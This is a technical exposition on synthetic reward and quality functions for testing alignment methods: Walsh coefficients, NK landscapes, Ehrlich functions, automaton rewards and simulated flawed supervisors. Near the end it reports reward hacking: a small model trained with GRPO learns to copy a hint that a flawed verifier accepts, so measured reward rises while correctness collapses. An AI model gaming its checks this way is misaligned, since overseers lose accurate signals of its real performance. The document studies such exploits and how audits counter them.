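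The order at which an interaction appears can be misleading. *Walsh coefficients and circuits for several alleles* (2024) gives an example in which scores are additive except that 110 scores slightly too high and 111 slightly too low. The first two bits interact, but in opposite directions depending on the third bit. Their pairwise coefficient averages over the third bit and is zero, so their interaction appears only at order three.

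Whether the parts of a quality function interact depends partly on the scale of the scores. If a bit string's score is its number of ones, squaring the score keeps the ranking of strings the same but creates an interaction between every pair of bits. Exponentiating the score instead creates interactions of every order. *Contrastive losses as generalized models of global epistasis* (2023) argues that a distortion of this kind can turn a function with few non-zero coefficients into one with many, which then takes much more data to learn by minimising squared error. Applying such a transformation to a quality function may therefore change how hard it is to learn, even though the best outputs stay the same.

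### Correlation between neighbours and spread of quality

A simple measure of ruggedness is the correlation between the scores of neighbouring strings. *Correlated and Uncorrelated Fitness Landscapes and How to Tell the Difference* (Weinberger, 1990) made correlations of this type central to its description of such functions. The correlation equals 1 − 2k/N, where k is the average order of the interactions, weighted by their Walsh shares of the variance. On ten bits, it is 0.8 for a plain sum, about zero for a random table, and −1 for parity.

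The table gives averages for NK functions on ten bits. The bits form separate blocks of K + 1, and each bit interacts with all the others in its block. Because the blocks are independent, the expected number of peaks is the product of the expected numbers for each block.

| K | Random numbers needed | Expected peaks | Variance a linear fit explains | Correlation between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
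| 0 | 20 | 1 | 100% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 40 | 4.2 | 67% | 0.73 |
| 4 | 320 | 28.4 | 16% | 0.48 |
| 9 | 10,240 | 93.1 | 1% | 0.00 |

Neidhart and colleagues note that other ways of choosing each bit's partners change the number of peaks but not the last two columns. Two functions with the same Walsh shares can therefore trap a search to different degrees, so counting the peaks is also useful. Their formula for the correlation gives 0.9 at K = 0 because it also includes the variation in average score between random functions. The correct figure for a single function is 0.8.

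The other useful diagnostic is the spread of quality under the base policy, measured by the standard deviation or the variance. When β is large, the tilt is mild, and the tilted optimum raises average quality by about the variance divided by β. With the raw NK formula and N = 10, the variance is about 0.0042 at K = 0 and 0.0083 at K = 9. At the same large β, average quality would therefore rise about twice as much on the K = 9 function because of its larger variance, not its interactions. Rescaling every function to the same variance before comparing them avoids this problem.

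A small spread can also slow training, as it did with Razin and colleagues' compressed reward. But a large spread alone isn't enough. Parity has a standard deviation of 1, the maximum for scores between −1 and +1, yet getting nine bits right earns no credit.

### The ten-bit example and its hidden defect

In the running example, q = m/4 − h, the four merits that m counts are purely additive. Each contributes a variance of 1/64 under the coin-flipping base policy, for a total of 1/16, or 256/4,096. The defect h occurs when the last six bits are all ones, which has probability 1/64, so its variance is 1/64 × 63/64, or 63/4,096. The two parts of the string are independent, so their variances add to 319/4,096, or 0.078, and the standard deviation is 0.28.

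In the ±1 coding, h is the product of (1 + xᵢ)/2 over the last six bits. Multiplying this out gives 64 terms, each with a coefficient of 1/64. Six of them are linear, and they contribute 6/4,096 to the variance. The best linear fit therefore explains (256 + 6)/319, or 82.1%, of the variance of q.

The linear fit to h keeps only the constant and those six terms. When the last six bits are all ones, each of these seven parts equals 1/64, so the fitted penalty is 7/64, or about 0.11, while the true penalty is 1. Adding higher-order terms to the fit recovers the penalty slowly.

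| Highest order in the fit | Coefficients | Variance explained | Fitted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 82.1% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 56 | 86.8% | 0.34 |
| 3 | 176 | 93.1% | 0.66 |
| 4 | 386 | 97.8% | 0.89 |
| 5 | 638 | 99.7% | 0.98 |
| 6 | 848 | 100% | 1.00 |

At order three, the fit explains 93% of the variance, as in Greene's example. The high R² was a fair description of Greene's fit, because none of the eight predictions was off by more than 5.5 on scores between 72 and 129. In the ten-bit example, the 16 defective strings make up only 1.6% of all strings but account for 89% of the linear fit's squared error.

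The linear fit gives the defective string of ten ones a score of 0.89, though its true quality is 0. It gives strings with three merits and no defect at most 0.83, so it ranks the defective string above all of them, even though their true quality is 0.75. If an experimenter uses the fit as the proxy at β = 0.25, the tilted policy produces the defect about once in 94 outputs, compared with once in 3,400 when tilting towards true quality at the same β. Average quality is only slightly lower with the fit, at 0.720 compared with 0.731.

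A rarer defect is even easier to miss. Under the earlier uneven base policy, where each bit is a one with probability 0.3, the best linear fit explains 98.6% of the variance, and its penalty for the defect falls to 0.011. The fit looks better because the test strings come from this policy, which rarely produces the defect.

The ruggedness measures don't reveal the defect either. The correlation between neighbours is 0.72, not far below the 0.80 of a plain sum. Every string that scores below 1 has a better neighbour, so there are no misleading peaks. The defect appears only in measurements that single out the worst cases, such as the largest error on any string or the average error on defective strings. Both are easy to compute from a complete list of outputs.

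An experimenter can also examine a trained reward model order by order. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a study of protein models, computes the Walsh coefficients of a model's predictions and of the measured values, and reports a separate R² for each order. In the ten-bit example, this would show whether a reward model had learned only the merits. R² is undefined for an order whose true coefficients are all equal, as they are here for orders seven to ten, so the experimenter has to compare those coefficients directly.

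Greene also describes an expansion that measures every effect from the all-zeros string instead of averaging over all strings. The defect, which the Walsh expansion spreads over 64 small coefficients, becomes a single order-six term of −1 and is much easier to see. However, the terms of this expansion are correlated, so they don't divide the variance into shares. It is better than the Walsh expansion for finding a particular harmful combination of features, but worse for describing a function as a whole.

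### Matching the structure to the question

| Structure | What it makes hard | Alignment question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Random table | Predicting the quality of unseen outputs, which is impossible | Does a method appear to succeed only by memorising? |
| Plain sum | Very little | Does the code work, and how many labels does a method need? With only a few bits that count, how do RLHF and DPO compare? |
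| Pairwise interactions | Judging a feature whose value depends on another | What happens when the reward model is too simple for true quality? |
| Parity | Making progress without partial credit | Can a method find good outputs when nearly right ones score no better? |
| NK function | Avoiding inferior peaks, with difficulty set by K | At what level of interaction does a method begin to fail? |
| Sum with a rare defect | Noticing a severe error in average results | Does a reward model with a good overall fit let harmful outputs through? |

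## Quality functions built from rules and patterns

Some requirements are all or nothing. For example, a program that doesn't compile earns no credit for speed, and a proof with a missing step is invalid. Such requirements are awkward to express as sums of small contributions. The defect in the ten-bit example was a simple rule about six bits, but it needed 64 Walsh terms. A quality function can instead consist of the rules themselves, written either as patterns that an output must contain or as a small machine that reads the output and accepts or rejects it.

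### Ehrlich functions

Stanton and colleagues introduced Ehrlich functions, a family of pattern-based functions named after the immunologist Paul Ehrlich. They wanted an easily computed stand-in for protein design. Most random strings of amino acids don't fold into anything a laboratory can measure, and a protein that does fold works only if certain amino acids are the right distances apart.

An output is a sequence of L tokens from a vocabulary of v tokens. A table lists the probability that one token follows another, and some of these probabilities are zero. A sequence is feasible if it contains no transitions with zero probability, and infeasible sequences score minus infinity.

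Feasible sequences earn their score from c motifs. A motif is a list of k tokens with fixed spacing, such as an A with a B two places later. For each position ℓ where the motif could start, let n(ℓ) be the number of its tokens that are in the right place. The motif's score is

h = ⌊q × max n(ℓ) / k⌋ / q,

where the brackets mean rounding down and q is a whole number that divides k. With q = k, every correct token earns credit, and with q = 1 only a complete motif does. The quality of the sequence is the product of its c motif scores. The maximum is therefore 1, and a zero on any motif makes the whole score zero. A later version passes each motif score through a response function before multiplying, to add interactions within a motif.

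Motifs chosen at random could require forbidden transitions, so the generator builds them so that a solution always exists. It draws one feasible sequence of c × k tokens, cuts it into c motifs and picks spacings that let all the motifs fit side by side. Laying the spaced motifs end to end and filling each gap with the token before it gives a sequence with a perfect score. The filling is always legal because the generator never forbids a token from following itself. Experimenters therefore know that the best score is exactly 1, even when the set of possible sequences is too large to list.

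### A six-letter instance

The three letters A, B and C can form 729 sequences of length six. Suppose each letter can be followed only by itself or by the next letter in the cycle A, B, C, A. There are then three choices for the first letter and two for each later one, so 3 × 2^5 = 96 sequences are feasible. Cutting the feasible sequence ABCA in half gives the motifs AB and CA. If the two letters of each motif must have one place between them, a perfect sequence needs an A with a B two places later, and a C with an A two places later. The guaranteed solution is AABCCA.

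Let q = 2, so that each motif scores 0, ½ or 1. AABCCC contains the first motif in full. Its fourth letter is a C, but its sixth isn't an A, so the second motif and the whole sequence both score ½. Changing the last letter to A gives the solution. Changing it to B creates the forbidden transition from C to B, and the score drops to minus infinity. AABBBB also contains the first motif but scores 0, because neither letter of the second motif is in a usable place.

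| Score | Feasible sequences, q = 2 | Feasible sequences, q = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 |
| ½ | 42 | 0 |
| ¼ | 11 | 0 |
| 0 | 18 | 71 |

The parameter q controls sparsity. Lowering it from 2 to 1 leaves the solutions unchanged but removes all partial credit. Motifs interact because their scores are multiplied, so the interaction depends on c. Taking the second motif from half complete to complete adds ½ if the first is complete, ¼ if the first is half complete, and nothing if the first scores zero. A larger k requires more tokens to be right together within one motif.

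The forbidden transitions determine which sequences are feasible, and the feasible share shrinks as sequences get longer. In this example, the share is (2/3)^(L−1) for sequences of length L, which is 13% at six letters and about 1 in 290,000 at 32. The ten-bit strings couldn't have this kind of constraint, because the generator requires every token to be reachable from every other. With only two tokens, forbidding either change would make one token unreachable from the other.

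A score of minus infinity also makes a neural network's exact average quality minus infinity, however well the network has learned, because it normally gives every sequence some probability, including infeasible ones. *Generalists vs. Specialists* (Chen, Stanton and colleagues, 2025) sets infeasible scores to 0 when computing training rewards. An infeasible sequence then gets the same score as a feasible one that lacks a motif, so it makes sense to report the share of feasible sequences separately.

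### Genetic algorithms, language models and a specialist

The first published baselines, from 2024, came from a genetic algorithm with a population of one million sequences. It kept the best sequences, recombined them and changed a few tokens at random. In one test, Stanton and colleagues used sequences of 256 tokens, fixed the motif length at 8 and varied only q. Performance fell between q = 8 and q = 4 and collapsed at q = 2. At q = 2, raising a motif's score can take four specific changes at once, but the algorithm typically searched only one or two changes away. They then tried 512 settings for q = 4, using over 200 billion evaluations. The best setting redrew about 3.7 tokens per sequence instead of one. It did better on most random seeds, but it produced far more infeasible sequences, and some runs barely improved.

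Chen and colleagues asked whether language models could compete with specialised optimisers. They first gave OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2 Flash Thinking a full description of one function, which had a vocabulary of 32 tokens, sequences of length 32 and four motifs of four tokens each. With eight samples, o1's best score was 0.0625, while Gemini found a perfect sequence. Most outputs were infeasible or scored close to zero. The test dates from January 2025, so it is weak evidence about current models.

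In the main comparison, the models received only sequences and their scores. A genetic algorithm generated the initial data over ten rounds. Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, then alternated between training on scored sequences and proposing improved ones, with 2,000 new evaluations per round. Chen and colleagues compared three ways of training it: supervised fine-tuning on examples of improvements, DPO, and their own loss, MargE, which also uses the size of each improvement. The specialist was LaMBO-2, a protein-design model with only 314,000 parameters in this experiment.

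Every method quickly found the optimum on the easiest of four functions, and none made real progress on the hardest, which had eight motifs of eight tokens, so neither function was useful for ranking the methods. MargE did best on the function from the prompting test, and LaMBO-2 did best on a version with sequences four times as long. Chen and colleagues had tuned settings only on the shorter version, so MargE's win may partly reflect that tuning. They note that LaMBO-2 has about 0.01% as many parameters as the language model, which makes it more practical when the scores are similar.

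DPO had particular trouble with feasibility. The share of infeasible sequences grew over the rounds, even though the model was receiving more labels. During training, the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected sequences fell, so probability must have moved to sequences outside the training data. Chen and colleagues think some of it went to infeasible ones. Tracking only the best score found so far would not have revealed the rise in infeasible sequences.

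### A safety constraint with an exact check

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) used the same 32-token function to test a safety method, treating infeasible sequences as unsafe outputs. The user chooses a tolerance α, the highest acceptable average rate of violations. The method needs a safe policy that already meets this tolerance and an improved policy, which can be trained in any way and may exceed it.

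The deployed policy gives each output a probability proportional to either its probability under the improved policy or a cap times its probability under the safe policy, whichever is smaller. Suppose that 5% of the safe policy's outputs and 80% of the improved policy's are infeasible, and that the ratio between the two policies' probabilities is constant within the feasible group and within the infeasible group. With a cap of 4, the infeasible outputs have a total weight of 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 and the feasible ones keep their full 0.2, so half of the deployed policy's outputs are infeasible. With a cap of 1, the weights are 0.05 and 0.2, so 20% are infeasible.

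To choose the cap, the method reweights past outputs to estimate the violation rate at each possible value, adding a worst-case allowance for the next output. It starts from the lowest cap and raises it, stopping before the estimate exceeds α. Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected violation rate is then at most α plus a term that depends on how much the chosen cap would change if one data point were replaced. The proof assumes exact weights, which take too much computation, so the experiments use approximations. An exact test of feasibility shows whether the approximate version still keeps violations within the tolerance.

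The safe policy was a Pythia model with 14 million parameters. Prinster and colleagues trained it on pairs of original and improved sequences from a genetic algorithm's history of about 100,000 sequences. They then ran 20 rounds of DPO, which they chose because its outputs were often infeasible in the earlier study. Without control, the share of infeasible outputs quickly rose above 80%. They could limit this share with control by choosing α, and scores still improved.

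At tolerances above 0.6, the controlled policies slightly outperformed the uncontrolled one, probably because they wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible sequences. However, a tolerance of 0.6 lets most outputs violate the constraint, so this benefit may not carry over to harms that people want to keep rare. The constraint is also unusually simple because checking it requires looking only at neighbouring tokens, whereas the harmfulness of a real answer can depend on the whole text and on who reads it.

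### Quality defined by a hidden automaton

A finite automaton reads an output one symbol at a time. It is always in one of a fixed number of states, and a table gives the next state for each state and symbol. The automaton accepts the output if it finishes in one of its accepting states. Parity needs two states, even and odd. Each 1 switches between them, and each 0 leaves the state unchanged. The current state is a short summary of the prefix, so dynamic programming works here if the base policy also depends on the prefix only through a similarly short summary.

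In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) tested whether a network rewarded only for acceptance learns to track the state. The network was a small recurrent model with about 63,000 parameters. At each step it had a 50% chance of choosing the next symbol, and otherwise the environment chose one at random. The network saw every symbol but never the state. It received a reward of 1 if the final state was accepting and 0 if not.

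Since the automaton is known, the best possible success rate follows from working backwards. With no steps left, the value of a state is 1 if it is accepting and 0 if not. With r steps left, it is

V(q, r) = ½ × (value after the best symbol) + ½ × (average value after a random symbol),

where q is now the state. For parity, an agent that controls the last symbol can always finish on an even count, and otherwise it has an even chance. The best success rate is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. Random play succeeds half the time, which is 0.67 of the optimum. Allchin reports every result as a fraction of the optimum in this way.

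As a second measurement, Allchin trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the automaton's state from the network's internal activity. When trained directly on the true states in a separate test, the same architecture predicted them perfectly, even on sequences four times as long as those in training. A failed probe therefore means that the network didn't learn the state from reward, not that it was too small to represent it.

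With A2C, a fairly weak reinforcement learning algorithm, the network reached 0.66 of the optimum on parity, no better than random play. The probe did no better than guessing. With PPO, the network reached about 0.80 and learned part of the state. With five times as much A2C training, it solved a task that required counting modulo 3 but did not improve on parity.

Allchin then used PPO to test 153 new random automata, of which 103 were permutation automata. In a permutation automaton, no symbol sends two different states to the same next state, so different states stay different whatever symbols follow. Parity has this property, but an automaton that accepts strings ending in 0 doesn't, because its state depends only on the latest bit. The probe failed on 86 of the 103 permutation automata and on 20 of the other 50. A likely reason is that later random symbols hide the effect of an early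 choice. On parity, one random symbol makes both final states equally likely, whatever came before it. Allchin proves a bound on this loss of signal, but only for policies that ignore later symbols, and describes it as a candidate explanation.

Networks rarely earned high reward without learning the automaton's state. The probe failed to recover the state on 106 automata, and networks earned at least 85% of the optimal reward on only two of them. Most networks that hadn't learned the state performed badly. On one task, the network's activity did reveal the state, but it still earned only 41% of the optimal reward. These two kinds of poor performance need different remedies, but they can't be told apart by reward alone. The evidence comes mainly from small recurrent networks. In a preliminary trial with Qwen2.5 language models, state recovery also declined on longer sequences, but no model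 earned high reward without the state.

### Binary and graded scores

A verifier gives the same score to a near miss and to nonsense. Suppose that only the string of ten ones is valid, and that a policy writes each bit as a one with probability p. Under the verifier, the average reward is p^10, and raising one bit's probability increases it at a rate of p^9. If the score is instead the fraction of ones, the rate is always 1/10, which is about 51 times the verifier's rate at p = 0.5. The two rates are equal at about p = 0.77, and above that the verifier's is higher. In this example, partial credit helps most at the beginning of learning and is a disadvantage near the end.

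Sampling makes the early problem worse. A batch of 64 coin-flip strings has a 6% chance of containing the valid one. If it doesn't, all 64 get the same reward, and GRPO gets no signal from the batch because it compares outputs within a group.

Partial credit also changes the optimal policy under a training objective. In the six-letter instance, if the base policy is uniform over the 96 feasible sequences and β = 0.25, 95% of the tilted optimum's outputs are perfect sequences under the binary score (q = 1). Under the graded score (q = 2), only 79% are, because half-finished sequences also gain weight. Most of this gap comes from a difference in KL divergence from the base policy, which is 1.10 nats for the binary score and 0.66 for the graded one. At 0.66 nats, the binary score would produce 81% perfect sequences. A comparison at equal β would therefore greatly overstate how much partial credit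 reduces the share of perfect sequences.

A quality function can reward progress without rewarding near misses. Allchin added a reward at each step based on the change in V, the best achievable chance of success. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final outcome minus a constant, so they don't change which policy is best, but they give the network immediate feedback on whether a choice helped. On parity, the probe's accuracy rose to 30 percentage points above always guessing the most common state, compared with a lead of at most 20 points in the comparison of A2C and PPO with only a final reward. However, computing V requires the automaton, and nothing comparable exists for the quality of an essay.

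### Shortcuts, unreachable solutions and accidental regularities

A policy can satisfy a rule more easily than the experimenter intended. In the six-letter instance, the two motifs can overlap as CAAB, so any feasible sequence that starts with these four letters is perfect, although the guaranteed solution uses all six. One of Allchin's candidate tasks was to produce the substring 0010 anywhere in the output, and random play did as well as the best strategy. Allchin excluded such tasks by requiring the optimum to beat random play by a clear margin. This filter may also have made shortcuts rarer among the 153 automata, so the figure of two in 106 shouldn't be read as a general rate.

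A rule can also be so demanding that the base policy never produces a solution. Chen and colleagues' hardest function uses sequences of 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 32. The chance that a uniformly random sequence contains a particular eight-token motif is at most 128/32^8, or about 1 in 8.6 billion, and a perfect sequence needs eight such motifs. No method made progress, even when starting from a genetic algorithm's results and receiving credit for every correct token.

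The generator can introduce regularities unrelated to the quality rule. In Ehrlich functions, repeating the previous token is always legal, so a model can produce feasible sequences by repeating one token, without learning which transitions are forbidden. The six-letter sequence AAAAAA even scores ¼. The generator also draws the motifs from the same transition table that defines feasibility, so common transitions are more likely to appear in motifs. A model trained to imitate feasible sequences may therefore score above average before seeing any quality scores. The experimenter can measure this advantage by training a policy on feasible sequences alone and comparing the quality of its outputs with that of sequences drawn uniformly from the feasible set.

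## Simulating an imperfect supervisor

In these experiments, an alignment method gets its labels from a supervisor, a program that looks up the true quality of each output and reports incomplete or inaccurate information about it. The simplest supervisor compares two outputs and always picks the better one. Real raters make mistakes and overlook things, so a method that works only with perfect labels isn't much use.

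In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) wrote a short program that simulates a supervisor with several common flaws, and trained simulated robots on its comparisons between clips of behaviour. Its settings control how reliably the supervisor prefers the better clip, how often it gives the wrong answer by accident, when it declares a tie, when it skips a pair because both clips are bad, and how much less the start of a clip counts than the end. They changed one setting at a time to isolate the effect of each flaw. The two algorithms they tested did fairly well with perfect labels, ties and skipped pairs, but often did badly when some labels were wrong.

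Perfect comparisons show which output is better but not by how much. A reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula can always fit such labels better by widening the gaps between its scores, so the gaps grow until training stops. Their final sizes depend partly on the training schedule.

### Bradley–Terry sampling and random flips

Noise can supply the missing information about size. In Bradley–Terry sampling, the supervisor prefers output y to output z with probability

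P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k[q(y) − q(z)])).

Lee and colleagues call k the rationality constant. At k = 0 the supervisor chooses at random, and as k grows it approaches the perfect supervisor. In the ten-bit example, a string with four merits and no defect scores 1, and a string with three merits and no defect scores 0.75. At k = 4, the supervisor prefers the better string with probability 1/(1 + e^−1), or 73%. If the alternative is the string of ten ones, which scores 0, the probability rises to 98%.

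The supervisor's chance of preferring the better string depends only on the product of k and the quality gap, so a value of k means nothing without the scale of the quality function. Of the 523,776 pairs of different ten-bit strings, 385,275 differ in quality. On those pairs, the supervisor prefers the better string 60% of the time at k = 1, 80% at k = 4 and 95% at k = 10.

Even when a supervisor is wrong on a fifth of pairs, its errors average out. With enough labels, a reward model that can represent the quality function recovers kq up to an additive constant. At k = 4 its scores are four times the true ones, so β has to be four times as large to give the same tilted optimum. This supervisor tests how many labels a method needs, but not whether the method can cope with a supervisor who is wrong about what is good.

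Random flips are another simple kind of noise. The supervisor chooses a label and then reverses it with probability ε, which Lee and colleagues set to 0.1. If the better output would win with probability p without flips, it wins with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) with them.

Flipping a fixed fraction of labels produces preferences that don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose a supervisor always knows the better string, but 10% of its labels are flipped. A string scoring 1 then beats one scoring 0.75 in 90% of comparisons, and the string scoring 0.75 beats one scoring 0.5 in 90%. Under Bradley–Terry, those two results imply that the string scoring 1 beats the one scoring 0.5 in 98.8% of comparisons, but the actual figure is again 90%, so no set of scores fits all three results. If all pairs appear equally often, the fitted scores still rank the strings correctly, but the gaps between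 them are distorted.

The experimenter also has to decide whether to redraw the flips each time or keep them fixed. Suppose a verifier should accept only the 63 perfect ten-bit strings but wrongly accepts 1% of the others. If it redraws the errors at every check, an imperfect string earns a reward in only 1% of attempts, so perfect strings still earn far more. If the errors are fixed, about ten imperfect strings earn a reward every time, and a policy can repeat one of them indefinitely. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) draws the same contrast for models learning to write code. Earlier researchers redrew their flips in every pass through the data and saw little damage at error rates up to 15%, whereas a real test suite makes the same mistake on the same task every time.

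### Ties

Small quality functions produce many ties. In the ten-bit example, 26% of pairs have equal quality. For these pairs, the supervisor can choose at random, leave the pair out or report a tie, which a reward model can treat as a preference of one half for each output. Lee and colleagues also let the supervisor declare a tie when the gap in quality is below a threshold. Such a threshold needs care on a coarse scale, because a threshold of 0.3 would count every quarter-point gap as a tie, and 69% of all pairs would be tied.

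Ties can be informative. Two defect-free strings with the same merits have equal quality whatever their last six bits are, so a tie between them is evidence that those bits have no value individually. A method that learns only from strict preferences may give such a bit a positive weight because it happened to appear more often in the winning strings. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) found that adding ties reduced models' reliance on such irrelevant features, and that well-chosen ties achieved about the same reduction as a larger number picked at random. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a supervisor that reported ties or skipped bad pairs was sometimes more useful than one that always picked a winner, notably on a hard task with a four-legged robot. Discarding all ties may therefore make a method look worse than it is.

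### Blind spots and biases

A supervisor with a blind spot can't read some feature that affects quality. In the ten-bit example, it might count the merits and ignore the last six bits, so its score is m/4 instead of m/4 − h. It ranks two defect-free strings correctly every time, but when only one string has the defect, it still chooses by merits alone. Collecting more labels from it doesn't help, because none of them reflect the defect. A judge who sees only part of an argument has the same kind of blind spot.

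Blind spots can also be partial. In one of Lee and colleagues' settings, each step of a clip counts 0.9 times as much as the step after it, so an event twenty steps before the end has 12% of the weight of one at the end. In the ten-bit example, the experimenter could let the supervisor subtract only a quarter or half of the true penalty for the defect.

A biased supervisor responds to a feature in the wrong way. It might treat the defect as a fifth merit, much as a reader might mistake confident nonsense for expertise, and score each string as m/4 + h/4. The string of ten ones then gets the highest score, 1.25, though its true quality is 0.

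Some biases don't depend on the output itself. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani et al., 2026) adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula for the order in which a rater sees two answers. With a bonus of 0.5 for the first position, the rater prefers the first of two equally good answers 62% of the time. Showing each pair in random order removes this advantage but makes the labels slightly noisier. When the scaled quality gap is 1, the better answer wins 72% of comparisons, compared with 73% without the bias. This bias does little harm because the policy can't control where its answer appears, whereas it can learn to produce a feature that the supervisor likes.

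The experimenter can also add a random error to each output's score and keep that error the same every time the output is scored. The distribution of these errors matters once a policy searches for high scores, because a heavy-tailed distribution contains a few very large errors that the policy can find.

### Raters who disagree

With several raters, there may be no single correct ranking against which to measure a supervisor's errors. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated this case with ten prompts that all ask for a favourite colour and ten colours as possible answers. They drew a central reward for each colour from a standard normal distribution. For each of 1,000 simulated raters, they added fresh noise from the same distribution to every reward and ranked the colours by the result. They then sampled 10,000 pairwise comparisons from these rankings and used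 them to fine-tune a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

If two colours' central rewards differ by 1, a randomly chosen rater prefers the higher one 76% of the time. A single rater whose taste varied from day to day in the same way would prefer it equally often. Comparisons without rater names therefore can't show whether people disagree or one person is inconsistent. The two cases call for different ground truths. If the noise is error, the best policy always gives the colour with the highest central reward. If the noise is real taste, the ground truth is the full set of rankings, and the experimenter has to choose how a good policy should take each rater's ranking into account.

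Kim and colleagues used two measures, win rate and proportionality. The win rate is how often raters prefer the trained model's colour to the original model's. To measure proportionality, they divided the probability that the policy gives each colour by the share of raters who rank that colour first, and reported the lowest ratio. If the lowest ratio is 1, every colour's probability is at least as large as the share of raters who rank it first.

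Ordinary preference training does poorly on the second measure. Kim and colleagues point out that if barely more than half of raters prefer one of two answers, RLHF without a KL penalty produces a policy that always gives that answer. Their alternative finds the lowest share of raters who prefer each colour in any pairing, which is an upper limit on the share who can rank that colour first. If only 30% of raters prefer green to red, at most 30% can rank green first. The method gives each colour a probability proportional to this limit, and a sharpness setting shifts probability towards the colours with the highest limits.

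| Method | Win rate | Lowest proportionality ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness 0 | 61.6% | 0.088 |
| Sharpness 0.01 | 69.6% | 0.018 |
| Sharpness 1 | 84.3% | 0.0003 |
| DPO | 85.7% | 0.0000 |

DPO had the highest win rate, so it would have looked like the best method to anyone who reported only win rates, but it left at least one group of supporters with practically nothing. Even the most proportional policy gave at least one colour less than a tenth of its supporters' share.

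Part of that shortfall is unavoidable, because pairwise comparisons don't reveal first choices. Suppose half of raters rank red, green, blue and the other half rank blue, green, red. Raters split evenly on every pair, and nobody puts green first. If instead half rank green, red, blue and half rank blue, red, green, the pairs still split evenly, but half the raters put green first. No method that uses only the comparisons can distinguish these populations, but the experimenter can, because the simulation stores every ranking.

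Kim and colleagues ran a similar test on ordinary instructions, using GPT-4.1 to classify the responses, and found a less clear trade-off. They attribute this mainly to the classifier's errors. In the colour test, they could instead compute the policy's probabilities directly from the model.

Disagreement among raters can produce cycles. If a third of raters rank the colours red > green > blue, a third rank them green > blue > red, and a third rank them blue > red > green, then two thirds prefer red to green, two thirds prefer green to blue, and two thirds prefer blue to red. No set of single scores for the colours can reproduce this pattern, and Frauen and colleagues name cycles as one reason Bradley–Terry rankings can be biased. Cycles are therefore useful for testing methods that assume a single hidden score.

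### A verifier that checks only the last pair

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, built a blind spot into a verifier and tested what a language model learned from it. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program's checks determine the reward.) Each prompt contains six digits, all ones or twos, and a rule that replaces each digit with a pair of digits, so the correct answer has twelve digits. The verifier accepts any answer in the right format whose last two digits are correct. It accepts 1,024 of the 4,096 possible answers to a prompt, but only one is right.

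Every prompt also includes a hint with a correct last pair and an incorrect beginning, so copying the hint earns full reward. Responses fall into three groups: correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, on examples of all three. In the main experiment, 30% were correct, 30% copied the hint and 40% were rejected answers. They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds without a KL penalty, using 320 responses in total, and repeated this with five random seeds. The final test used 32 prompts that combined familiar rules and inputs in pairings the model had not seen in training.

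Some runs added audits, which reveal whether an accepted answer is correct. The method uses the errors they find to estimate which change to the model would make accepted errors more likely. It removes the part of this change that would affect the overall acceptance rate, then applies the reverse of what remains to the model.

| Training | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5% | 39.1% |
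| GRPO, no audits | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, all accepted answers audited | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO, half audited | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| GRPO, a quarter audited | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Without audits, the acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while the model lost nearly all its ability to do the task. This happened with all five seeds. When 40% of the initial examples were correct and 40% copied the hint, correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%.

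A small number of audits was enough to reverse the outcome. Auditing a quarter of accepted answers took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing all of them. The apparent advantage of auditing a quarter rather than half is smaller than the variation between seeds. A simpler correction, which skips the step that protects the acceptance rate, did just as well by the end (98.4% correct with full auditing) but improved more slowly. After five rounds, it had reached 65.6% on a separate set of prompts, compared with 85.0% for the full method.

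The experiment's design made both the exploit and the remedy unusually likely to work. The researchers had taught the model to copy the hint before reinforcement learning began, so the results show how fast training can amplify an exploit the model already knows, but provide little evidence about how easily a model would discover one. The audits were always right, and any accepted answer could be audited. Auditors who couldn't detect the errors the verifier missed would not have caught the exploit.

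Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record alone can't reveal accepted errors. Their proof compares two worlds where the same verifier gives the same labels. Every accepted answer is correct in the first world, but some are wrong in the second. The prompts, responses, rewards and gradients follow the same distribution in both, so any alarm based on them must go off equally often. Likewise, no correction based only on this record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking correct answers. The proof doesn't cover outside knowledge. An engineer who audited a few of the twelve-digit answers by working through them would soon notice the problem.

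The damage also depends on the initial policy. In a simpler simulation with exact gradients, Moya and colleagues kept the verifier and initial acceptance rate the same and varied the initial share of accepted answers that were wrong. Correctness rose throughout training when that share was 10%, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%.

### Setting and reporting the strength of a flaw

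The most common measure of a supervisor is its accuracy on pairs, or how often it prefers the better output when the two differ in quality. Another is the correlation between the supervisor's score and true quality on outputs from the base policy. Both measure the supervisor on typical outputs. A third measure, its error on the outputs that optimisation will reach, can give a very different result.

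The table compares three supervisors for the ten-bit strings. For Bradley–Terry sampling, the score is what a reward model would recover from unlimited labels, divided by k. The other two supervisors apply their own scores without noise and break ties at random. The error is the score minus true quality, averaged separately over the base policy's outputs and over those of the score's own tilted optimum at β = 0.05.

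| Supervisor | Accuracy on pairs | Correlation with quality | Error under base policy | Error after optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry sampling, k = 4 | 80.5% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Blind to the defect | 97.9% | 0.90 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Counts the defect as a merit | 96.9% | 0.83 | 0.020 | 0.88 |

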